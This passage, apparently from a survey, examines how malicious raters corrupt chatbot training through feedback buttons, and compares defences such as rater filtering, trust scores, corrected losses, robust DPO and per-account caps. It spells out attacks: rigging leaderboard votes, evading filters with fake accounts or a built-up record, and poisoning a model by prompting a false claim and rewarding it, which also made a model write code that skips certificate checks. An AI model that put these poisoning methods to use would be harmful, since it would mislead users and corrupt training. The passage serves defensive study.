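None of the filters worked against gaslight trolls. The error rate was 21% without filtering, 28% with the combined method, and 38% with per-user removal. Only soft bootstrapping did not raise it.

Nobody else in the training data writes such hard, hostile messages and labels them correctly, so the classifiers meant to catch the false labels learn to agree with them. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of what it removed was honest. Some of those honest labels were probably helpers' "unsafe" labels, since a classifier that has learned to call hostile messages safe will flag those as wrong. The filter would then be deleting the evidence that could have corrected it. Ju and colleagues themselves point to the hard messages and the lack of correctly labelled ones like them.

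That explanation does not cover per-user removal. It removed 63% of the false labels and no correct ones (100% precision), but the final classifier was far worse than with no filter. The paper doesn't explain why. A developer can't tell from a filter's precision and recall alone whether it helps, and has to train the final model and test it.

The gaslight case also matters because it resembles a real risk. Ju and colleagues point out that a chatbot that learns from users' messages without labels in effect treats every message as acceptable. A user who writes abuse is then in the position of a gaslight troll without rating anything.

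### From simulated trolls to real users

The researchers checked their main finding on 527 messages that real people wrote to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Crowdworkers again judged each message by majority vote. Since the users had not labelled their own messages, an existing safety classifier supplied the score f, and g was the average of f over the same user's other messages. For various values of α, Soft PURR found the bad messages more accurately than the per-example method.

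This shows that people who write one bad message to a chatbot tend to write more. The test contained no ratings, so it does not show whether people who give one false rating tend to give more. In the BlenderBot audit, abusive users still flagged answers with reasonable accuracy.

The closest thing to a test on ratings came a year later with BlenderBot 3x, the retrained version of the chatbot. Xu and colleagues had 94,428 likes and flags from the public and used most of them to train a reward model with 400 million parameters. They then trained it again after per-user removal. On messages where three crowdworkers had all agreed, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. If those messages came from the 8% of crowdworker annotations that the researchers had set aside for testing, there were at most about 1,800 of them, and the gain could be partly luck.

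Even taken at face value, the gain is far smaller than the eight points that per-user removal achieved against label-flippers in SafetyMix. This is to be expected, because every SafetyMix user has about ten labels, while BlenderBot's users left only a little over two ratings in each conversation that had any. With the same illustrative classifier as before, a rule that removes everyone with at least half their labels in dispute removes 87% of trolls and 15% of helpers when each user has ten labels, but 86% of trolls and 51% of helpers when each has two.

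Trolls are also presumably much rarer among the public than in a benchmark where they are half the users. If 5% of raters are trolls and everyone has ten labels, about three-quarters of the accounts that this rule removes will belong to honest people. If the rule instead requires seven disputed labels out of ten, two-thirds of the removed accounts will belong to trolls, but more than half of the trolls will stay. Having fewer trolls in the training data would improve the classifier, which would help honest users somewhat, but it would not help with ratings that are hard to predict because people's tastes differ.

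When Xu and colleagues trained the final chatbot, they used a cruder rule, discarding positive examples from any user who had written something unsafe during the conversations. This fits the audit, in which likes from abusive conversations were only slightly better evidence than no rating.

All of these methods require the developer to know which ratings came from the same person, so a company that unlinks feedback from users' identities, as Anthropic does, would have to score the raters before unlinking it.

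Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, also looks for anomalies by comparing the distribution of each user's ratings with past distributions, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). In simulations on that site's data, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a statistical test of a voter's whole record could detect crude manipulation but missed attackers who imitated typical preferences. A troll who rates honestly except on one subject would be at least as hard to find, so this kind of targeted poisoning needs separate defences.

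### When an expert looks like a troll

A pharmacist might ask a chatbot ten questions about drug interactions, get nine answers that are fluent but wrong, and flag all nine. Most other users cannot check such answers and like them, so a classifier trained on their ratings predicts likes for all nine. The pharmacist ends up with a 90% disagreement rate, the same record as someone who flags good answers out of spite, so per-user removal deletes the pharmacist's ratings.

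The filters measure disagreement with what other raters would probably have said, and they treat that disagreement as a sign of bad faith or carelessness. But real raters include experts, and groups whose judgement of what is offensive or helpful differs from the majority's, so the filters could wrongly flag honest, careful raters. SafetyMix could not reveal this problem, because every message in it has one correct label and every helper knows it.

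Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often filters confuse dissent with spam. Of the 22 datasets they considered, two had many people answering the same questions and spammers identified by other means. One contains safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of whom were spammers. The other is a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their own work, 40 of whom were spammers. The researchers ranked the raters with three common methods, all three based only on the answers people gave, and removed the lowest-ranked raters step by step.

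On the safety ratings, the two better methods did best when they removed only 2% to 4% of the raters, although 15% were spammers. On the survey, no method classified raters more accurately than leaving everyone in did. Removing more than about 5% of the raters moved the average answer further from the genuine raters' average, and the people removed were often genuine raters who disagreed.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The minority who stood out were less random than honest raters, because they kept giving the same answer. A filter based on agreement easily misses someone who always picks the most popular answer. Similarly, in SafetyMix, Soft PURR caught only 6% of the false labels from trolls who always answered "safe".

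The comparison with chatbot ratings is loose because these spammers were paid workers in a hurry who weren't trying to corrupt a model, and the filters compared people who had answered identical questions. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that the spammer labels may contain errors. But the result undermines the assumption that unusual raters are mostly bad ones, and it suggests setting θ high enough to remove very few people.

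### Would a stronger model judge better?

SafetyMix used a tiny classifier. A current model contains far more information about drug interactions and could support the pharmacist's rating when most users disagree. This would improve results for many subjects, but it would help least where the user has knowledge the model lacks.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured this with written corrections in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 cases from public chat logs in which users had criticised an answer, and had a model revise each answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. A version of Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

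A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without access to the feedback. When only the revision made with the feedback had fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time if Gemini had written the revisions and 54% of the time if Qwen had. In the remaining cases, it picked the uncorrected answer or rated the two as tied.

The figures from real conversations are shaky because another model judged whether a revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed poorly with a human check (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers therefore also planted errors in good answers, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition, and agreement there was 0.81. In the informative cases with these planted errors, the judging model chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 81% for Qwen's.

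Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions and split the cases by whether Gemini could fix the error unaided. Gemini picked the right revision 88% of the time when it could, and 72% when it had needed the user's feedback. The experiment used written corrections and pairs of answers, so the percentages will not carry over to thumbs-downs, but models will probably still be worse at judging feedback about errors they could not have fixed themselves. A strong model used as the filter would catch more crude trolls than the old classifier, but it would make a disproportionate share of its mistakes on the thumbs-downs it could learn most from.

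### Telling dissent from bad faith

One remedy is to drop the assumption that each item has a single true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds on MACE, an established statistical method that estimates the probability that each rater answers honestly. MACE assumes that honest raters all give the same answer. NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each group of raters, so members of a group don't lose credibility when their group consistently disagrees with the rest.

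The researchers simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and varied the amount of spam and of real disagreement between the groups. NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgements better than models trained on the alternatives for real ratings of politeness, but there was no significant difference for ratings of offensiveness.

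To use NUTMEG, a developer must know which group each rater belongs to and have enough ratings from small groups. In the simulations, five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority was 30% of the raters, but it took more than fifteen when the minority was 10%. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader and at most one rating, so a developer would first have to pool similar answers. Trolls could also abuse the method by coordinating. They would then disagree with everyone else as steadily as any real minority, and if the developer forms the groups from people's behaviour, NUTMEG could give the trolls a "true label" of their own.

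Another way to judge raters is by how consistent their own ratings are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar items more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a set of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

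The pharmacist would pass this test because the pharmacist's flags follow a stable standard, whatever the crowd thinks. A troll who always answers "safe" would also pass, because those ratings are perfectly consistent. The test detects people who rate carelessly or have no real opinion, but it offers little protection against determined liars. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether the resulting data makes a better model, and the reversed verdicts show only that the choice of filter matters.

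Fleisig and colleagues recommend using evidence from outside the ratings, such as how long a person spent on the task and how they answered test questions with known answers. A chatbot developer can't give users test questions, but can check some of the chatbot's answers afterwards, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Users who rate these answers accurately deserve some trust, though skill at judging code is only weak evidence of skill at judging medical advice.

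Finally, people can review the disputed cases. Ju and colleagues note that volunteer editors deal with vandals on Wikipedia and suggest that engaged chatbot users might do the same, though they did not test this. Only a small share of accounts combine a consistent record with strong disagreement, and these are the accounts where an automatic filter is most likely to discard valuable ratings. Before deleting the pharmacist's ratings, a developer could ask another pharmacist to check three of the flagged answers.

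## Weighting raters and limiting what one account can do

Deleting a user's ratings is an all-or-nothing decision, and filters often get it wrong. A developer can instead keep every rating and give doubtful ones less weight. The pharmacist whose flags look like a troll's would then lose only some influence. To set the weights, the developer needs to estimate how often each person is right.

### Estimating each rater's errors

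Statisticians have had a method for this since 1979, when Dawid and Skene published *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It needs no answer key, but several people must rate the same items. Suppose five people have each rated the same hundred answers. The method takes the majority vote as a provisional truth, then alternates between two steps until the estimates settle:

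1. Compare each person's ratings with the provisional truth, to estimate how often that person flags good answers and likes bad ones.
2. Recalculate the probability that each answer is bad, trusting people with low error rates more.

The method can learn even from a rater who consistently lies, by inverting that rater's ratings. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman found in simulations that removing prolific malicious raters made the method less accurate, because it had been learning from their inverted ratings (*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, 2014).

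Chatbots rarely produce the data that this method needs, because few answers get more than one rating. The developer then sees only how often each user flags:

flag rate = P(bad) × P(flag | bad) + P(good) × P(flag | good)

Someone who flags 30% of answers may have received many bad ones, or may be flagging good ones out of spite. The equation has three unknowns, and more ratings from the same person don't add another equation. Dekel and Shamir (2009), in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*, describe the same difficulty with search engines, which are trained on clicks although their operators cannot choose who clicks on what. Even where repeated labelling is possible, they consider it wasteful because the same effort then covers fewer items.

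The developer therefore needs an outside yardstick for comparing users who never rated the same answer. One option is an audited sample, but audits are thin. In the BlenderBot 3 data, crowdworkers checked about 9% of the rated messages, so most people who left two ratings probably had neither of them checked. The other option is a trusted model that judges every rated answer. It covers everybody, but it makes mistakes, and the developer has to allow for them. If the model is right with probability *c*, the user is right with probability *t*, and their errors are independent, they will agree at a rate of

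a = t × c + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

which gives t = (a + c − 1) / (2c − 1). If the model is right 70% of the time, a user who agrees with it on 38% of answers is probably right about 20% of the time. For the pharmacist the formula fails, because the model's errors about drugs are not independent of the subject.

### What one flag is worth

With a yardstick in place, the developer can treat a flag as evidence. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, the chance that a bad answer gets a flag divided by the chance that a good one does:

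odds of "bad" after the flag = odds before × P(flag | bad) / P(flag | good)

In the BlenderBot audit, the ratio was about 4.8 overall, about 7 for off-topic flags and about 2 for flags marked "other". If a trusted model estimates a 5% chance that an answer is bad, an average flag raises that chance to 20%. If the model's estimate is 50%, the same flag raises it to 83%.

A pharmacist might flag wrong answers about drugs fifty times as often as correct ones, a ratio of 50. A flag from that pharmacist would raise the probability that an answer is wrong from 5% to 72%. Somebody who flags at random has a ratio of 1, so their flags don't change the probability. A troll who mostly flags good answers has a ratio below 1, which makes their flag evidence that the answer is good. But counting such flags in an answer's favor is risky, because a troll who works this out can start rating honestly and have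 those honest ratings reversed. Setting a minimum ratio of 1 is safer.

Most users leave too few ratings for anyone to estimate both probabilities. A developer can settle for one number, the share of ratings on which the user agrees with the yardstick, but the raw share is erratic. A person who disagreed on their only rating would score zero. A smoothed trust score avoids this by starting everyone with some imaginary ratings. Under a Beta(8,2) prior these are eight agreements and two disagreements, so

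trust = (8 + agreements) / (10 + ratings)

A user who disagreed once in one rating scores 8/11, or 0.73. One who disagreed eight times in ten scores 10/20, or 0.50.

The smoothing protects newcomers but also makes trolls harder to spot at first, because after two ratings the score can only be between 8/12 and 10/12. A smaller prior would separate raters sooner, but it would also give more of them low scores because of bad luck. The developer can choose the prior's size by testing which size best predicts agreement on later ratings.

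### Soft labels and corrected losses

A trust score can enter training as a weight or as a soft label, and the two have different effects. A weight multiplies the rating's contribution to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A flag with a weight of 0.5 still pulls a reward model towards certainty that the answer is bad, but half as hard. A soft label changes the destination. If the developer gives the flag a probability *q* of being right, and the model puts the chance of "bad" at *p*, the loss is

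−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = q, so a soft label of 0.7 pulls the model towards 70% and no further.

Soft labels prevent overconfidence, but they don't undo the errors in the ratings. Suppose users are wrong at random 30% of the time, and many of them rate clearly bad answers. With ordinary labels, 70% of the targets are 1 (bad) and the rest are 0, for an average of 0.7. If the developer softens the labels to 0.7 and 0.3, the average falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The model still predicts that the answers are bad, but less confidently than with ordinary labels.

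Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived a loss that cancels the errors on average. Let ρ_bad be the share of rated bad answers that users like by mistake, and ρ_good the share of rated good answers that they flag. L_bad is the loss the model would incur if the answer were known to be bad, and L_good the loss if it were known to be good. For a flagged answer,

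corrected loss = [(1 − ρ_good) × L_bad − ρ_bad × L_good] / (1 − ρ_good − ρ_bad)

For a liked answer, "good" and "bad" change places.

The BlenderBot audit implies error rates of about 0.16 for ρ_bad and 0.37 for ρ_good. Suppose the reward model puts the chance that an answer is bad at 0.9. Then L_bad is −log 0.9 = 0.105 and L_good is −log 0.1 = 2.303. The corrected losses are

- for a flag, (0.63 × 0.105 − 0.16 × 2.303) / 0.47 = −0.643
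- for a like, (0.84 × 2.303 − 0.37 × 0.105) / 0.47 = 4.032

If the answer is bad, 84% of its ratings will be flags and 16% likes, so the average loss is 0.84 × (−0.643) + 0.16 × 4.032 = 0.105, the same as with a correct label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.457, and the model would be penalised for a confident, correct prediction.

The correction makes single ratings produce larger swings, so the developer needs more ratings. The proof also assumes a bounded loss, but this loss is unbounded, and a large model that memorises its training data could keep pushing the loss on flagged answers further below zero.

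It also assumes that the developer knows the error rates. Natarajan and colleagues tuned them by cross-validation in their experiments. If the rates are uncertain, it is better to guess too low than too high. Suppose users mislabel 20% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A developer who assumes 10% undercorrects, and the average target for a bad answer comes to 0.875 instead of 1. A developer who assumes 30% gets an average target of 1.25. A probability can't exceed 1, so the model keeps reducing its loss by becoming more certain.

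### Robust training on pairs

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the same correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the ordinary loss is

L(w, l) = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − log(p(l)/p_ref(l))])

where p_ref is the reference model's probability and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If raters reverse a share ε of the pairs at random, the robust version is

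[(1 − ε) × L(w, l) − ε × L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

An older variant, conservative DPO, has a plus sign in place of the minus and no division, which makes it a soft label.

In one test the researchers trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews positively. They reversed 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. On this partly reversed data, robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO also scored 0.99 when trained on clean data. The test suited robust DPO because the reversals were random and the researchers had already dropped pairs of similar quality. On a public dataset of real preferences, with an assumed error rate of 10%, robust DPO raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

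According to their analysis, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels, where ε is the fraction of pairs labeled wrong. That is about 1.6 times as much when 10% of the pairs are wrong, and 25 times when 40% are.

The method could make a targeted attack worse. Ordinary DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 when updating the model, and the robust version adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 2 when ε is 0.4, to that weight. Reversed pairs get the extra weight too, so the method relies on correct pairs being the majority. If trolls supply most of the ratings on a narrow subject, it will push the model harder towards what they want.

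Later methods drop the single error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of reversal for every pair. A pair with a 50% chance has no effect on training, and one with a higher chance can count in the opposite direction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight. In simulations, its relative error was 0.026 lower than robust DPO's when reversals were random and 0.030 lower when they depended on the features of the pair. Reversing suspicious pairs gave no better estimates than mostly discounting them, so a developer loses little by discounting them, which is more cautious.

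Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, deal with an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. Their method removes the K pairs with the greatest effect on training, or smoothly reduces the weight of those pairs. In a simplified model, they prove limits on the damage from up to K reversals. The developer has to choose K without knowing how many labels the attacker reversed. Honest pairs can also have a large effect on training, so the method can remove or down-weight them too. This introduces some error, which they account for separately in the proof.

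All these methods need pairs, so for thumbs-downs the corrected loss for single ratings is the more direct fit, usually inside a reward model.

### Raters who adapt

Attackers can use any published rule for scoring raters to learn how to score well. Jagabathula and colleagues studied this problem for crowd workers who label overlapping sets of items. Their simplest rule uses only items on which workers disagree. For each item, it splits one penalty point among those who said "good" and another among those who said "bad", then averages each worker's penalties across items. If nine people like an answer and one flags it, the nine get a penalty of 1/9 each and the dissenter gets 1.

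In the paper's simulation of 100 workers, about 30 of them adversaries, removing the 15 workers with the highest penalties cut the number of wrongly labelled items by up to 26%, depending on the attack and on how the remaining labels were combined. But the paper also proves that no rule based on labels alone can stop colluders who see the honest labels first. In the simplest case, there is one honest worker and one adversary who gives the opposite answer on every item. Swapping the two would produce equally plausible data, so no calculation can tell which one is honest.

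A chatbot troll usually cannot copy this attack, since other people's conversations are private. But trolls can still agree with one another as consistently as honest users do, and then the developer needs information from outside the ratings to tell the two groups apart.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) shows that learning can work even when less than half of the data is genuine and the rest could be anything. False data that resembles the genuine data can do only limited harm, and false data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster, so the paper's algorithms produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right. A small verified sample can then be used to pick the right candidate, and the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

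For a chatbot, this suggests fitting separate reward models to different clusters of raters and paying experts to check the answers the models disagree on. The guarantees come from mathematical settings much simpler than a language model, and they require the verified examples to come from the same distribution as the genuine data, so an audit of general conversation would not show which cluster to believe about drug interactions. The developer should also keep the audited answers secret, because attackers who recognise them can rate only those honestly.

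Some raters exaggerate real opinions. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to move the trained model closer to what they want. It proves that a single strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, the rater gains influence over the features that matter by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

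With *k* raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit. The proof uses a classical voting theorem, under which such a rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. This worst-case result doesn't predict how a method will perform in practice.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each feature, allowing cautiously for uncertainty. Suppose five users want formality levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. The mean and median are both 4. If the last user claims to want 10, the mean rises to 4.8 but the median stays at 4. However, two thumbs-downs are too few to estimate a person's preferences, and fake accounts can control the median once they outnumber real ones.

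### Caps and fake accounts

A more practical defence is to limit how much any one person can change the model. Dekel and Shamir built this limit into the training of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier in which each example's influence on the result can be measured. Examples that contradict the rest have the most influence, so the average influence of a malicious rater's examples is unusually high. The method keeps each rater's average close to the overall average, and allows less deviation for people who rate more.

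The method was tested on news articles with 100 simulated raters, of whom up to 40 reversed every label. With 40 such raters, it cut the extra error they caused to about a fifth on three of the six tasks. A simpler version, in which each rater covered one topic, is closer to how people use chatbots. It usually helped at low and moderate noise, but its advantage disappeared once more than 35% of the labels were false.

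A cap on total weight works with any model. If an account has left *n* ratings and the cap is C, each rating gets a weight of

min(1, C / n)

multiplied by the trust score if the developer uses one. Suppose 10,000 honest users leave three ratings each and one troll leaves 3,000. Without a cap, the troll supplies 9% of the ratings. With C = 10, the troll's share falls to 0.03% and the honest users lose nothing. An enthusiast with 200 careful ratings would count for no more than somebody with ten, though.

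The troll can have a larger share of the weight on a rare subject than it has overall. If only 40 of the honest ratings concern a particular airline and the troll uses its whole allowance of 10 there, it has 20% of the weight on that airline. Adding a second cap, of 2 per subject, would reduce this to about 5%.

A troll can get around a cap by using fake accounts. With 300 accounts leaving ten ratings each, the troll is back to a weight of 3,000. Lowering the cap to 3 forces the troll to use 1,000 accounts to reach that weight, and it doesn't reduce the weight of the honest users in this example, so the cap should be close to the number of ratings ordinary people leave. Trust scores help little here, because every new account starts at 0.8.

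An attacker can also build up a good record first. An account that rates 30 answers honestly has a trust score of 38/40, or 0.95. After ten false ratings its score is still 38/50, or 0.76, which is higher than the score of the honest newcomer who disagreed once. The cap limits this attack if old ratings still count towards it. With C = 10, each of the 40 ratings has a weight of 0.25, so the ten false ones add up to 2.5 before the trust score reduces them further. The attacker would need about 1,200 accounts to reach 3,000, and would have to supply 36,000 honest ratings, although another chatbot could probably write most of them.

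### What fake votes cost

No developer has published how hard it is to corrupt a chatbot through its rating buttons. The closest measurements are of attacks on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank models by users' votes on anonymous answers. An attacker who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers. Researchers simulated these attacks on copies of the voting data.

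In January 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that moving the fifth-placed model to first would take 3,127 false votes. The attacker would have to sit through about 206,000 match-ups to cast them, because the model appears in few. Lower down, where models have fewer votes, 381 were enough to lift one by four places. The total cost follows a simple formula:

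cost = (actions / actions allowed per account, rounded up) × price of an account + actions × price of an action + cost of learning to recognise the model

Without defences, only the last term matters, and the researchers estimate it at $440. Requiring logins makes each account more expensive, and rate limits increase the number of accounts an attacker needs. The researchers estimate that refusing repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to train a new detector for each prompt. Moving a model from fifth place to first would then cost roughly $450,000. This defence fails if the attacker can recognise the model by a hidden watermark. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, and said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

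Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. The ranking fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also shifts the target's position, and the attacker can use every match-up. Adding 20,000 false votes to about 1.7 million real ones raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. Some models gained places with only hundreds of false votes. *InterPol* (2026) has since shown that better recognition of anonymous models makes the attack even more efficient.

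Min and colleagues also measured three defences. Suspending people who gave the same response over and over removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. A statistical test of each voter's record caught a more sophisticated attack, but when the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results worked across accounts, but even under the strictest setting the target still rose six or seven places.

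The attackers could imitate normal voters because the ranking is public. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* also tested adding a little noise to the published scores, so that attackers who copied the errors could be detected. More noise caught more attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate. A chatbot developer can instead keep its reward model's scores private.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that, in a dataset of about 100,000 votes, many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If the same holds for chatbot ratings, about a hundredth as many false ratings could corrupt the results for a subject with a hundredth as many ratings.

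They also found an attack that needs no false votes. An attacker who knows that a model is unusually good at Hungarian can ask all the questions in Hungarian and vote honestly. Up to 10,000 such prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and some models moved with as few as 500. These voters would get high trust scores because they agree with everyone else about which answer is better. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, but an attacker can choose groupings less obvious than language. Chatbot users also choose their own questions and then rate the answers.

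## When one user writes the prompt and rates the answer

An ordinary troll gives bad ratings to whatever answers they see. This makes the training data noisier and the next model somewhat worse, but it doesn't lead the chatbot to say anything in particular. A targeted attacker wants the chatbot to repeat a specific statement to everybody, for example that a certain airline has lost its operating licence. This attacker can rate answers on every other subject honestly and so earn a high trust score.

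Users can only rate answers that the model has written, and a chatbot that has never come across the rumour won't bring it up. But users also write the prompts, so an attacker can mention the rumour in a prompt, get the model to state it, and then press thumbs-up. The developer's data now includes a false statement that the chatbot wrote and the attacker marked as good.

If the user asked for a certain kind of answer and the model gave it, a crowdworker who audits the conversation could reasonably agree with the user's thumbs-up. A filter that looks for ratings that don't fit the conversation would then not flag the rating.

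### Drawing out a statement and rewarding it

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *LLM Hypnosis* using only an ordinary user's access. Earlier attackers could succeed by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data, according to the summary in *SAFER* (2025), but they had to insert or alter the training examples themselves.

The attacker writes prompts that make the model about as likely to produce the false statement as a normal answer, and rewards only the false statement. If the model almost never makes the statement, the attacker has nothing to reward, but a thumbs-up also has little effect when the prompt makes the statement certain, because training cannot make it any more likely. Between these extremes, each rating shifts the model towards the false answer.

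Models often follow such prompts. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave the false statement in 47% and 68% of trials, respectively. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 gave it in 43%. The researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the results, so this shows only that greater ability did not prevent the first step, in which the model gives the false statement.

### How far the false answers spread

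For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. A tenth of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The rest came from a public dataset and stood in for honest users' ratings. After training, the researchers removed the attacker's framing and asked the model to choose between a false statement and a sound one.

Some of the false statements described an animal that doesn't exist. Before training, Zephyr chose the false statement about 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts also contained the question that other users would later ask. When the attacker could write the training examples directly, it did so 97% of the time.

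A model that chooses at random between two options will pick the false one half the time. The 51% could therefore mean that training had destroyed the model's confidence in the true answer without making it favor the false one. The 65% is harder to explain this way.

False financial news was easier to plant. Zephyr chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards. Adding ordinary ratings did not weaken the attack much. In the 2025 version of the paper, 1,000 poisoned ratings had an 85% success rate when mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones and 73% when mixed with 10,000. The 2026 version gives the ratio for the 73% result as 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings. This tenfold difference greatly affects how much effort an attack takes, but by either count the poisoned ratings were a small minority of the data.

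The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, Zephyr gave its normal answers about the animals and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The model was able to learn the false statements, since an attacker who could write the training data got them into 93% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues expect more poisoned ratings to close the gap, but one preliminary run is weak evidence for this.

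Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded code that skips a standard check on the identity of the website it connects to. After the usual 200 poisoned examples, Zephyr included this flaw in 60% of its free answers to the test tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to train a model to favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, developers should worry less about invented animals than about bad behavior the model is already capable of, such as writing careless code.

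Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely moved. In the experiment with direct access to the training data, for example, they fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A developer who checked only general ability before release would not notice the attack.

The version of *LLM Hypnosis* for a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, adds a test of DPO and calls the vulnerability "not loss-specific". But the effect under DPO was small. The paper gives 11% for the multiple-choice questions, without making clear whether this is the rate or the increase, and 5% for free answers. It describes these results as comparable to KTO's 51% and 65%, which seems generous.

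*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar weakness in DPO, although the attacker in that study could write the training pairs. When a tenth of the pairs were poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the effect carried over only partly to the answers they generated for new prompts. One explanation the paper offers is that DPO only has to widen the gap between two answers, which it can do without making the poisoned answer likely.

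The experiments do not show how a commercial chatbot would fare. The results come from a handful of planted claims and one small model, with a second as a cross-check. The honest users were simulated. Commercial providers may also filter their data in ways that outsiders cannot examine.

### Why the lesson leaves the attacker's prompt

Training on a rated conversation changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. If the attacker's prompts resemble the questions other people ask, some of the change carries over to those questions. This fits the rise from 51% to 65% when the attacker's prompts included the question itself.

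*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. Models trained with prompts that openly asked for an unwanted trait were less likely to show that trait later, under ordinary prompts. The proposed explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it generally. By that logic, if a prompt draws out a false statement, training on that statement should have less effect on the model's answers to other prompts.

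The attacker's prompt may partly inoculate the model. The prompt makes the model produce the false statement only about half the time, so the ratings can still make the statement more likely, and that increase could spread to other prompts. Partial inoculation would also explain why poisoning through prompts worked less well than writing the data directly. But this is a guess, since the inoculation experiments used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, not ratings.

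A follow-up, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), examined which prompts bring the suppressed behaviour back. The best predictor was how closely the model's internal representation of a new prompt matched that of the training prompts, and similarity of wording was a weaker one. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. If the result also holds for planted facts, an innocent question could bring out the false answer even if it shares little wording with the attacker's prompts.

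Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings fail to dilute the poison because they push the model in unrelated directions, while the poisoned examples all push it in the same one. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and cover letters contain no correction about the airline. If so, the attack depends more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share, and a large provider is not safe merely because it collects a lot of data. Capping the number of ratings per account still makes poisoned ratings harder to supply.

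### Dropping answers that the prompt supplied

Hillel and colleagues did not test a defence. The defence papers of 2025 and 2026 deal with related attacks, so we can only infer how well their methods would work here.

An obvious rule is to discard a rating if the answer's main claim was already in the prompt. The developer could compare the prompt and the answer, or measure how much less likely the answer becomes when the model sees only the question. A large drop in likelihood would show that the rest of the prompt had supplied the content.

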